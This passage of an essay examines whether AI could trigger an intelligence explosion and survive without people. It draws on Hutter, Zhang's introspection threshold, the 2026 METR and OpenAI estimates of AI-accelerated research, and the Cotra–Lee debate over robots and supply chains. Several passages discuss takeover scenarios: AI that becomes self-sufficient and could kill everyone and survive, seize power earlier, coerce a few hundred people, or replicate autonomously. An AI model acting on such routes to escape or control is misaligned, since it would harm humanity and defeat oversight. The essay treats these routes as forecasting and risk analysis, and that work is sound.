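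So falling research productivity is not enough to prevent an explosion, and Thorstad's last objection is stronger. If vast increases in computing power produce only slightly better researchers, the amount of research will not keep up with its growing difficulty, though it might if the extra chips ran more copies of the same researcher. A million copies could do a great deal, but they would tend to have the same ideas and would have to wait for the same experiments to finish. The dispute over premise 3 depends largely on how much those copies would add, and arguments about past industries can't settle it.

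### From inside and outside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, asks who would notice an intelligence explosion. He describes the machines as a society of programs living in a simulated world. He calls the programs insiders and the ordinary people watching from the real world outsiders.

Suppose first that the computers running this world get faster, and that the programs and their surroundings speed up together. The insiders notice no change in themselves, but if they have a window onto the real world, they see it slow down and eventually almost stop. In the four-year series, each generation takes two years of the designers' own time, so insiders see intelligence rise by 10 per cent every two years, for ever, while outsiders see all of this happen within four years.

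The outsiders might not see intelligence either. For a while they could record what was happening and play it back in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. But an efficient society would probably compress its messages, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. Hutter suspects that the society would soon look to them like an odd physical process. Neither group would then have witnessed an intelligence explosion, and Hutter wonders whether one would have happened at all.

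People would notice the hardware, however, because robots would have to build the new computers. Hutter imagines an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes a better and better computer, and an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers of the same kind. An inward explosion would be interesting to watch and would end when the matter reached the best possible arrangement. An outward one would compete with people for resources, and people would soon be unable to escape it.

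Hutter's main point is that speed is not the same as intelligence. Walsh makes the same point by adapting a remark of Vinge's, saying that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Extra speed helps when a program uses it well, for instance by searching further ahead. But performance on some tasks has a limit. For example, no player, however fast, can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses.

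Intelligence as a whole might have a ceiling as well. Hutter and a colleague define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. Intelligence cannot explode on this scale, but it could on the scale 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score. A machine that went from 0.99 to 0.999 would then have become ten times as intelligent. Walsh notes that changing the scale can also make growth look slower, because exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers replies that only scales that fit our ordinary judgements of intelligence should count. That is reasonable, but we have never had to judge anything more intelligent than a person.

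Hutter doubts that people are near the upper limit of intelligence. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, and nothing suggests that human intelligence is the highest possible. The practical question is what machines can do in a given amount of real time, which outsiders can measure as long as they understand the tasks.

### The introspection threshold

Good's 1962 machine had to learn its own construction before it could design a better one. Zhang and colleagues made a similar idea precise in July 2026. They start from von Neumann's critical complexity, below which machines can build only simpler machines. To copy itself, a machine needs a description of its own structure. They propose that a machine must also be able to run that description to improve itself, so that it can find out what it would do and where it would go wrong. They call this *introspection*, although it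 does not require consciousness.

A program can contain a complete working model of itself by using a single description twice, as von Neumann's self-copying machine does. Programmers know the method from the *quine*, a short program that prints its own text. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the general theorem that, for any computable procedure that turns one program into another, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version.

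Zhang and colleagues choose a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result, and rewrites the program to get a better score. The step limit is necessary because a simulation without one might never finish. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that applies this procedure to itself. Its output is a new program that can do the same, producing a series of self-revisions.

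They then prove that a program organised in this way can become any other program through a finite series of changes, including programs with a different method of improvement. They also prove that any self-contained program that can completely and deliberately modify itself must have this organisation, with a description of itself and something that can read it. The *introspection threshold conjecture* is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts out with this organisation.

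The mathematics does not guarantee improvement. "Any other program" includes all the bad ones, and whether the series goes up or down depends on the scoring, so the problem of a missing measure remains. Zhang and colleagues say this, and they do not claim to have proved anything about existing AI.

Experiments suggest that language models have only "quasi-introspection". Models can estimate fairly well which questions they will get right, but it is less clear that they do this by introspection. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, but a study of 21 models found no such advantage when the models judged grammar. A model's reflections on its own reasoning sometimes reinforce a mistake. A model also cannot read all its own parameters at once, because they take up far more space than the text it can consider.

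The conjecture seems plausible for a program that works on itself in isolation, but an explosion may not start that way. Engineers improve AI without a description of their own brains, and a machine that designs a separate successor needs to understand the successor more than itself. The description can also be quite short. Zhang and colleagues allow that it need not list every parameter, and an AI company's training code is a recipe from which a model grows, much as an animal grows from its DNA. A model can read and edit that code. Whether it crosses the threshold depends, as with Dalek, on where one draws the boundary of the system. A language model alone is probably below the threshold, but one combined with the training code, the computers and the authority to start a training run might not be.

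### What the laboratories measured in 2026

For most of its history, there was no direct evidence for or against premise 3. In November 2026, an outside evaluator and two AI companies published statements about how much AI is speeding up AI research.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5th. Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

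This is relevant to premise 3 because it suggests that better AI is already speeding up the improvement of AI. The models are not AI+ in every respect, but that may not matter, since Chalmers allows for a loop that starts below the human level. The estimate covers one company and well-specified tasks, where a program can most easily measure its own improvement. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers speed up.

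In the growth equation, the percentage growth rate of intelligence is k I^(p−1). If that rate doubled only because the machines became more intelligent, their intelligence doubled if p is 2, or rose about a thousandfold if p is 1.1. But k might have changed instead. Giving every researcher a much better tool could double the growth rate once, after which it would hold steady, with no explosion. Kendiukhov similarly argues that we cannot tell from growth under human designers what p will be when machines take over, though a curve that bends upwards before then would be a clue. METR seems to have found such a bend, but several values of p could fit it.

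*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI on November 18th, estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that delivers models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

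These figures mainly support premise 2, since they show AI helping to extend the method that produced it. They also weaken Walsh's objection that skill at a task does not carry over to improving AI, because the task here is improving AI. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and the mix may have changed between March and October. If they now give the agents harder work, the improvement is larger than it looks. A few hours is also short compared with a research project, and some completed tasks may not have been worth doing.

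The uneven results fit Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If all of OpenAI's research consisted of tasks like these, and the agents did their 46 per cent instantly, people would still take as long as before to do the other 54 per cent, so the research would go less than twice as fast. Much larger gains would require the agents to do nearly everything.

People still take part in both companies' research, so it is closer to what Weston and Foerster call co-improvement than to a machine improving itself. They recommend co-improvement because they expect people and AI together to make faster progress than AI alone for now, and to have more chances to correct its course. Vinge, who allowed for superhuman teams of people and computers, would count this as an intelligence explosion, but the experts who replied to Altman in July would not.

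Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On November 10th, Anthropic said in an amended filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on the overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This statement and METR's finding five days earlier can both be right if the threshold requires a larger speed-up than METR estimated.

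The statement also concerns premise 3, but as a forecast. It is evidence of what a well-placed company believes, since a company has some reason not to tell investors that it has crossed one of its own danger lines. It adds no evidence that the proportionality thesis will hold, but a later measurement could. METR could repeat its estimate after another generation of models, with about the same number of researchers and chips. The pace should have risen again if p is above 1, but should be about the same as in October if AI has only given researchers a better tool.

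## Self-sufficiency: whether AI could survive without people

The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic was in research. People made the chips that the models helping with that research ran on, replaced broken parts in the data centers, and operated the power stations that supplied the electricity. If everyone died tomorrow, even a model that could redesign itself would stop when the electricity did, probably within days.

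Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposes the end of this dependence as a milestone for forecasters. Her January post there, *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), describes a population of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain the industry. The population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself until it reached hard physical limits, even if every human suddenly died. Cotra thought that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten, though AI clearly lacked the necessary abilities at the time.

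She wants a new milestone partly because people have watered down the old one, artificial general intelligence (AGI). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI, she recalled a conference panel whose moderator asked whether AI that can do everything humans can do was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands. Eight out of ten then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked how both could be true, they said that AGI was a loose term and that it had more or less arrived. Whether AI could survive without people is harder to define so loosely.

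Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed a similar working definition of AGI in 2025. Cotra points out that her milestone, unlike his, depends on more than ability. An AI system might be capable of running a power station while people still ran all the power stations. If those people died, it might not be able to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed. Such a system would pass a test of ability but, unless it found some clever way out, would fail Cotra's.

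She regards this as an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, so deployment should follow ability by no more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a longer delay disagrees with her about the future of AI, not just about the definition of a term.

She is mainly interested in whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too, so the milestone is the earliest point at which they could kill everyone and survive. They could still seize power earlier and make people do the physical work, as Colossus does in Jones's novel. A weaker threshold, autonomous replication and adaptation, requires only that an AI system can copy itself to other computers, obtain the resources to keep running and adapt to obstacles, all on hardware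 that people maintain.

### What stands behind one power supply

A server's power supply usually fails because its fan or its capacitors, which smooth the current, have worn out. A robot with a spare could replace the whole unit. To make a new one, robots would need copper wire for the transformer, metal foil for the capacitors, a circuit board, power transistors and a control chip, which come from several different factories.

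The chip has the longest production process. In Cotra's outline, robots would mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. The control chip in a power supply is much simpler than an AI processor, but making it still requires a working chip factory, which itself contains many power supplies.

A power supply also needs electricity, so the machines would have to maintain generators and transmission lines, as well as the buildings that keep the chips dry and cool. Cotra compares this upkeep to the way our bodies constantly repair and replace their parts.

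The robots that maintain an AI's hardware also need spare parts. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, write that a humanoid robot typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, which are precision gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Manufacturers make them to tolerances of a few thousandths of a millimetre. A robot that changes power supplies will eventually need a new gearbox in its wrist, so an AI living without people would need the industry that makes gearboxes as well as the one that makes power supplies.

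A large enough stock of spare parts could delay most of the need to manufacture replacements. At the failure rates in Meta's training cluster, a thousand spare power supplies would last about fifty years, if they did not deteriorate in storage. If every faulty processor also had to be replaced, fifty years would require about 50,000 spare processors, three times as many as the cluster contained. Power supplies are therefore among the easier parts to keep in service, while processors would run out much sooner and come from the most demanding factories.

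Even a complete copy of today's industry would not be enough for the machines to survive for centuries. Cotra expects them to exhaust particular mines and power sources and have to find others, to deal with heat and pollution from their own factories, and to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. She thinks they would have to discover new science to do this. She also expects a self-sufficient population to start an intelligence explosion, but she leaves that out of the definition because she wants it to be minimal.

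### Twenty-one technologies, rated by a chatbot

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, tried to list everything that AI would need to survive in the physical world. The Tokyo researcher began by asking ChatGPT, which suggested ten categories. Further conversation, together with Yamakawa's own knowledge, produced 21 technologies in five groups:

- **Hardware (seven):** self-repair, self-diagnosis, manufacturing and replacement, spare parts and materials, robustness and security, physical protection, and self-replication.
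- **Resources (three):** a lasting energy supply, efficient use of energy, and obtaining raw materials.
- **Recognition and sensing (two):** identifying objects and events, and the sensors needed to do so.
- **Learning and adaptation (four):** four methods of machine learning, such as learning by trial and error.
- **Communication and cooperation (five):** two kinds of communication, and three abilities to do with ethics.

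The hardware and resource groups cover most of the power-supply example. Case 1 is self-diagnosis, cases 2 and 3 use up spare parts, case 4 is manufacturing, and case 6 includes energy and raw materials.

Yamakawa then had language models rate how difficult each technology would be, from level 1, which engineers could achieve within a few months to several years, to level 5, which might take more than a century. The models gave each technology four ratings, for AI with people on hand to help, with people helping remotely, with no people on Earth, and with no people in space. Yamakawa did five runs, three with versions of ChatGPT and two with Google's Gemini.

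Four of the runs produced broadly similar results. Every technology became harder as human help decreased, and the hardest were self-replication, obtaining resources and the ethical abilities. Without people, AI in space would need more than a century. For AI on Earth, two runs produced estimates of a century or more for many of the technologies, and the other two produced estimates of several decades to a century for nearly all of them. Yamakawa concluded that reaching full independence without human support would probably take over a hundred years at the current level of technology, mostly because of the hardware, and that human help could shorten this considerably.

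The fifth run, the second with Gemini, reversed the pattern. Everything became easier as human help decreased, and most of the technologies in space got a rating of 2.5, which would mean a few decades at most. Gemini may have got the scale or the columns backwards. Yamakawa took the result more seriously and worked out, partly in conversation with Gemini, why space might be a good place for self-sufficient machines. The reasons include plentiful sunlight and the absence of regulations. Some are weak. One is that temperatures near Earth hardly vary, but the next includes temperature changes among the main causes of faults in space.

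It is hard to put much weight on ratings that can reverse when the same model answers again. Agreement between the other four runs is not strong evidence either, since the models learned from much of the same text and may have repeated the same conventional opinion. The first run used a version of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021, before most of the recent progress in AI. Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions too much, but adds that human forecasts often lack clear logic too.

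The list is more useful than the ratings, but it includes abilities that Cotra's definition doesn't require. For example, adherence to human ethics got the highest difficulty rating in the scenario with no people around to help, but a population of machines could run a mine without it, especially if no people were left alive.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's milestone is a single point, and reaching it might take a long time. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she suggests measuring machines' progress in any sector of the economy by imagining that all the people in it stopped work.

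Without people to do the work, farm output would fall by 100 per cent. Tractors and combine harvesters have transformed agriculture, but they would sit unused, and everyone would starve, as they would have in the year 1000. Removing the machines instead would also be a disaster, and Cotra thinks yields would probably drop by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 per cent because people and machines depend on each other.

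A sector reaches *adequacy* when it would still produce something without people, even if only at a tiny fraction of the old pace. It reaches *parity* when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people, who may still be better at many important tasks. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. Chess reached supremacy some time ago. A person working with a chess program can still draw against another program, but only by accepting all of their own program's moves, so the person adds the cost of their food without improving the play.

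Cotra applies these three thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. Production means everything physical that goes into making and running AI, including chip factories, the firms that equip them and power stations. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives her median dates for the two parity milestones. The table combines these dates with the order and spacing she describes.

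| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years, and possibly already | After research supremacy |
| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of research parity | After production parity |

Adequacy in research is difficult to observe, because barely adequate AI agents would be much worse than a company's staff, and no company would hand over its research to them to find out. When Cotra wrote the post, she thought that teams of agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks, but she could also imagine tens of thousands of them producing a lot of terrible code that slowly moved the field forward.

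Adequacy in production is a little weaker than self-sufficiency. If a million AI chips failed at about the rate suggested by Meta's cluster, 60,000 would need replacing each year. An automated industry that made 10,000 new ones a year would be adequate, because its output would be above zero, but the chip population would still die out. For the population to grow, the industry would have to make more than 60,000 a year. Cotra describes production supremacy as well past the point where AI is barely self-sufficient.

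The essay from Redwood Research gives later medians, early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a version of production parity that also includes the ability to win wars. It also warns against treating the gap between two such medians as the likely length of the second step. Suppose that each of two steps is equally likely to take one, two or nine years, independently of the other. Each step has a median of two years, but the median for both together is ten, because at least one of them will probably take nine. The gap between the median for the first step and the median for both is then eight years, much longer than the second step's own median. Cotra's gap of about two and a half years between research parity and production parity may therefore overstate how long she thinks the change would usually take.

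All these dates are older than METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra as saying that, by her reading, the company had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. His *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That is a reason to move the research dates earlier. The production dates would follow only if mines, factories and robots can also be sped up, which Cotra's best-known critic on this subject doubts.

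### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, argue about this with Clara Collier of the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, but Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

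Lee's main reason is experience. Six years earlier he had seen Starship's small wheeled robots delivering lunches on a university campus. They worked well and seemed to need no further breakthrough, and he wrote that they were about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee is not sure exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repairs, the need for human support and thin profits. Self-driving cars followed a similar pattern. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly, but it proved very hard to predict when it would handle 99.99 per cent.

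This is a good argument against confident dates, but it does little to show which obstacle will hold up self-sufficient AI, the question most of the discussion is about.

Cotra notes that companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and she leans towards thinking they are not very useful because they have bad brains rather than bad bodies. If she is right, better AI could quite suddenly make robots useful, including ones already built. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force to pick something up without crushing it, whereas dancing looks impressive but is fairly easy for a robot. As Collier understands him, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers do not even have sensors that could record the signals a hand relies on. Other kinds of sensor might make up for this, as laser scanners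 make up for the limits of cameras on self-driving cars.

Denain and Rivière offer some evidence for Cotra's view. Software has often compensated for crude hardware, and the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Lee himself accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people gave the world's machines bigger knobs.

Factory results from 2026 suggest that both have a point. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports that a humanoid in a Xiaomi car factory succeeded at 90.2 per cent of its attempts to feed nuts to a machine in March and 98 per cent in July, against about 99 per cent for people. Its error rate fell almost fivefold in four months. But it managed only 90 per cent on two newer tasks, one of which was sorting flexible panels. If fitting a power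 supply took twenty actions, and each succeeded 98 per cent of the time, the whole job would succeed about two times in three, unless the robot noticed its mistakes and tried again.

Repair also differs from most factory work because it begins after something has gone wrong. Xiaomi's success rate in unusual situations rose from almost 37 per cent to just over 63, according to company figures cited by Леви in *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод*, a commentary for the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. That is fast progress from a low base. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* says that when humanoids face a task they have not been well trained for, "the system falls apart rapidly".

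Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to get from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that production had been doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The current supply of two types of reducer would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer went into a humanoid.

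They also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to soar. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million robots a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. If production stayed at 10 million a year, reaching 100 million robots would take another ten years, as Lee expects. If production kept doubling every year, it would take about three years, early enough for Cotra's forecast. The estimate assumes that people run the factories and that robots don't help build robots, so it may be too cautious for a world with very capable AI.

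Lee agrees that once production takes off, its growth is fairly easy to extrapolate. His stronger objection is that the robots may then wear out too quickly. If the motor in a robot's elbow grinds down after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will want it, however cheap it is. A human body, by contrast, can work for ten, twenty or thirty years, and a cut finger heals by itself.

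A robot's lifespan matters even more without people, because robots would have to build their own replacements. Denain and Rivière's figures imply that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, or roughly 8 to 23 hours of labour per robot. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes humanoids in a Chinese bearing factory that take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. At that pace, a robot would need about 20 to 60 hours to do the same assembly. If it wore out after a week of continuous work and could not be repaired, it would spend roughly a tenth to a third of its life assembling its replacement. In the remaining time, it would have to help make gearboxes and motors, run mines and power stations, and do whatever work the robots were built for. If it lasted ten years, the share of its life spent on assembly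 would be negligible.

The published trials do not show how long the robots last. About a dozen humanoids in the bearing factory handled some 60,000 parts in a year. Even at 40 seconds per part, that is less than 700 hours of loading, or under 60 hours per robot. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* describes a longer test at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where a single model of humanoid ran for more than 1,250 hours over eleven months and loaded 90,000 metal parts. It repeated the same operation throughout, in a space prepared for it. No carmaker had published evidence that its humanoids paid for themselves. According to Chip.pl, Xiaomi has not disclosed how often its robot needed servicing.

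### What the chip workers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem, and much of this *tacit knowledge* has never been written down.

Cotra has two replies. First, automating those workers' jobs would be profitable, so companies will probably train AI on what the workers know before any such disaster. Second, AI might become good enough at learning in general to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first reply depends on the incentive to automate, which Collier thinks is strong because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC cannot keep up with demand for AI chips, and efforts to build factories in America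 have run short of trained people. Lee wonders how much a factory would gain, since he expects that machines already do most of the routine work and that people are there because the machines sometimes need fixing.

If so, chip factories still need people mainly for repair. A repairer has to work out what has gone wrong with an extremely complicated machine, where the fault may be new, and can't simply put in a new part. This seems to favour Cotra's second reply over her first, because only general skill at diagnosis would help with faults that training on past ones didn't cover.

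Collier also asks about the thousands of components further up the supply chain, where a company would have less to gain from automating each job. The industry that supports AI is hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Cotra expects robots with general skills to cover these jobs together, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time from the same broad training. Her forecast therefore needs general-purpose robots, because a separate machine for every task would probably leave too many gaps.

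### How many people would be left

AI may need people for a long time, but fewer and fewer of them. Cotra guesses that the present AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She asks Lee to imagine a time when a thousand people with no special training would be enough, wearing cameras and earpieces so that AI could tell them what to do.

Lee thinks that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but with tens of millions of people instead of a thousand. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might do most of the physical work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee doesn't accept this either, because a few thousand people could not be in all the places where they would be needed. People have to climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under floors to connect them. If a mine in Chile produces something essential and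 a robot there can do 99 per cent of the work, a person still has to be at the mine for the other 1 per cent.

The number of people matters to Cotra because an AI system trying to seize power could hardly coerce or persuade tens of millions of them without anyone noticing, but it might be able to control a few hundred. For this reason, she thinks the weaker milestones may be more useful to governments than full self-sufficiency.

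Lee's expectation about the last 1 per cent also fits her definition of adequacy. He predicts that companies will keep buying cheap, specialised machines, such as arms bolted to the floor, and hire a person to carry parts to them, unload them and repair them. A business can grow very rich this way, with machines doing 95 or 99 per cent of each job. But if the person is essential, output without people is still zero, as it is on a farm with a shed full of tractors. Even very high levels of automation are therefore weak evidence that self-sufficiency is close. A robot that takes over the remaining jobs would be much better evidence.

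For that reason Lee is watching humanoid robots, especially their cost and how easily people can repair them. If the robots spread quickly, he will accept that he was too cautious. Cotra would also count specialised machines. She wants somebody to map the whole system that produces AI, record what people and robots do at each stage, and track how many people the system could lose before the AI population suffered.

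### Routes without robots

AI may have ways to support itself other than robots made of steel and plastic. Cotra can imagine very intelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots to do laboratory research, which might lead to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She suggests in her January post that AI might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which would multiply within hours and use common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such a population would not need a quartz mine or a gearbox factory, and would have no part resembling a power supply.

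Lee also thinks biology may have advantages that ordinary manufacturing cannot match, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. A hand that heals may also need a completely different technology, which he thinks could take decades to develop, even with AI's help.

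They disagree about how far intelligence can replace experiments. Cotra says it is hard to be confident that minds far beyond ours would have only a very low chance of finding a shortcut. That is fair, but she is claiming only that nobody can rule it out, which is much less definite than her case for robots. Much of the research would also have to start in ordinary laboratories, with equipment that people maintain.

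## Whether self-repair is necessary or sufficient for a singularity

A computer's ability to repair itself indefinitely could be sufficient for a singularity, necessary for one, both, or neither. A condition is *sufficient* if it guarantees a result, and *necessary* if the result cannot happen without it. Heavy rain is sufficient to wet a street but not necessary, because a burst pipe would also wet it.

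Writers on the singularity sometimes use "necessary" and "sufficient" loosely. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) give one "necessary" condition, AI with general intelligence, and two "sufficient" ones, that the AI can be copied and that people find out about it. They presumably mean that the three conditions are sufficient together, since bacteria copy themselves without bringing about a singularity. They treat the question of copying as settled by von Neumann's self-copying machine, although that machine depended on a ready stock of parts.

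### From repair to redesign

An argument that leads from self-repair to a singularity would need premises something like these:

1. A machine that can repair itself understands how it works.
2. A machine that understands how it works can redesign itself to be more intelligent.
3. Each redesign helps with the next, so the machine eventually surpasses people.

A bacterium is a counterexample to premise 1. When ultraviolet light damages one strand of its DNA, enzymes cut out the damaged stretch and rebuild it by copying from the opposite strand. The bacterium does this without understanding anything. The STAR computer also understood nothing when it switched to a spare unit, since it did so without working out why the old one had failed.

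A machine can also restore a design that it could never have invented. For instance, if a disk fault corrupts an AI model, a simple program can restore it exactly from a saved copy. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that the inside of such a model is totally incomprehensible, because its knowledge is spread over a huge number of parameters and it has no separate parts that an engineer could examine or change one at a time. The program can still restore the model because it only has to copy each number back to its original position.

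Premise 1 is more plausible for a machine that can repair *any* fault, including those its designers never thought of. A HAL-like computer that traced an unfamiliar fault in its power supply would have to know a good deal of electrical engineering. But it would not need to understand what makes it intelligent, which premise 2 requires.

Even complete understanding might not be enough for premise 2. A good mechanic can find any fault in an engine without knowing how to design a more efficient one, since that depends on materials and arrangements the engine doesn't contain. If HAL's mind were a neural network, Erden would expect two more obstacles. HAL could not improve one part of the network separately, and learning something new would tend to destroy what it already knew.

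Erden probably overstates how much this holds AI back. Developers regularly add abilities to large models, and AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). But if redesign can go ahead without anyone understanding how the models work inside, then understanding and the ability to repair both matter less to redesign than premise 2 suggests.

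Premise 3 can fail even if machines do all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe two ways in which better algorithms affect the search for still better ones. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the search. Progress speeds up by itself only if

(direct effect) + (effect on capability) × (effect of capability on the search) > 1,

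where each effect is the percentage change that follows from a change of 1 per cent. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress gradually fades. If the last value rises to 0.7, the total is 1.06 and progress accelerates.

In a rough estimate for September by Cunningham and colleagues, a one-point rise on an index of AI capability seemed to make AI research about 9 per cent more productive. That gain had been rising, but it would need to reach about 15 per cent for the loop of AI improving AI to sustain itself.

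Even a brilliant repair adds nothing to the total, because a repaired machine is only as good as it was before.

The history of life is probably the best evidence that self-repair is sufficient for a singularity. The first cells could maintain and copy themselves, and humans descend from them, though most descendants of the early bacteria are still bacteria. But this took around four billion years, and it depended on copying mistakes and competition between the copies. A single computer on a spaceship has no copying mistakes or competing copies, and the more accurately it restores itself, the less it will change.

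### A fast-improving machine with human technicians

Suppose an AI system rewrites its own training code so that each version is a better researcher than the last, but it never repairs anything. Technicians replace its power supplies, and other people run the power station. If the system becomes far more intelligent than any person, Vinge's singularity has happened without self-repair.

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any *growth* in human labour or other outside inputs, so it can still depend on the same number of technicians every year. Cotra's self-sufficiency is much more demanding, because the machines must manage with no human labour at all.

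Someone who thinks self-maintenance is necessary could reply that this growth would stall because machines would have to wait for slower people. They could also argue that the people whose work the growth depended on would still control it, so it would not be a singularity.

### What a slow step costs

The first reply depends on how much of the work stays slow. A formula known as Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers with many processors, gives the effect. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI, where the slow part is whatever is new enough to need human judgement. If a share h of the work stays at human speed and the rest runs s times faster, the total speed-up is

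1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Suppose a project would take people 100 days. If 5 days of work stay at human speed and machines do the other 95 days' work 100 times faster, the project takes 5 + 0.95 = 5.95 days, which is about 17 times faster. Even with infinitely fast machines it would take 5 days, so the project can't be sped up more than 20 times.

| Share at human speed | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Limit |
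|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20 per cent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5 per cent | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A speedup limit of 20 would not be a stall, since it would still fit a decade of research into six months. The formula also assumes that machines wait while people work, but they usually don't have to wait for repairs. Meta's training cluster, for example, could keep running without a failed processor until a technician dealt with it. The number of repairs depends mainly on the amount of hardware. If the same cluster did research 100 times faster, about one power supply would still fail every eighteen days.

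Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions as the counterpoint to Amdahl's, suits this situation better. It keeps the time fixed and lets the amount of work grow. If human work fills 5 per cent of a year and machines running 100 times faster work for the rest, the machines do about 95 years' worth of work. This holds only if the larger project needs no more human work than the smaller one.

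People can also change jobs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that if people had to keep one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twenty-fold before it needed more workers. In the 100-day project, putting 20 times as many people on the slow part could cut it from 5 days to a quarter of a day and raise the limit from 20 to 400. That is plausible for replacing power supplies, which many people could learn to do, but less plausible for a series of experiments in which each depends on the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this kind of objection to the usual models.

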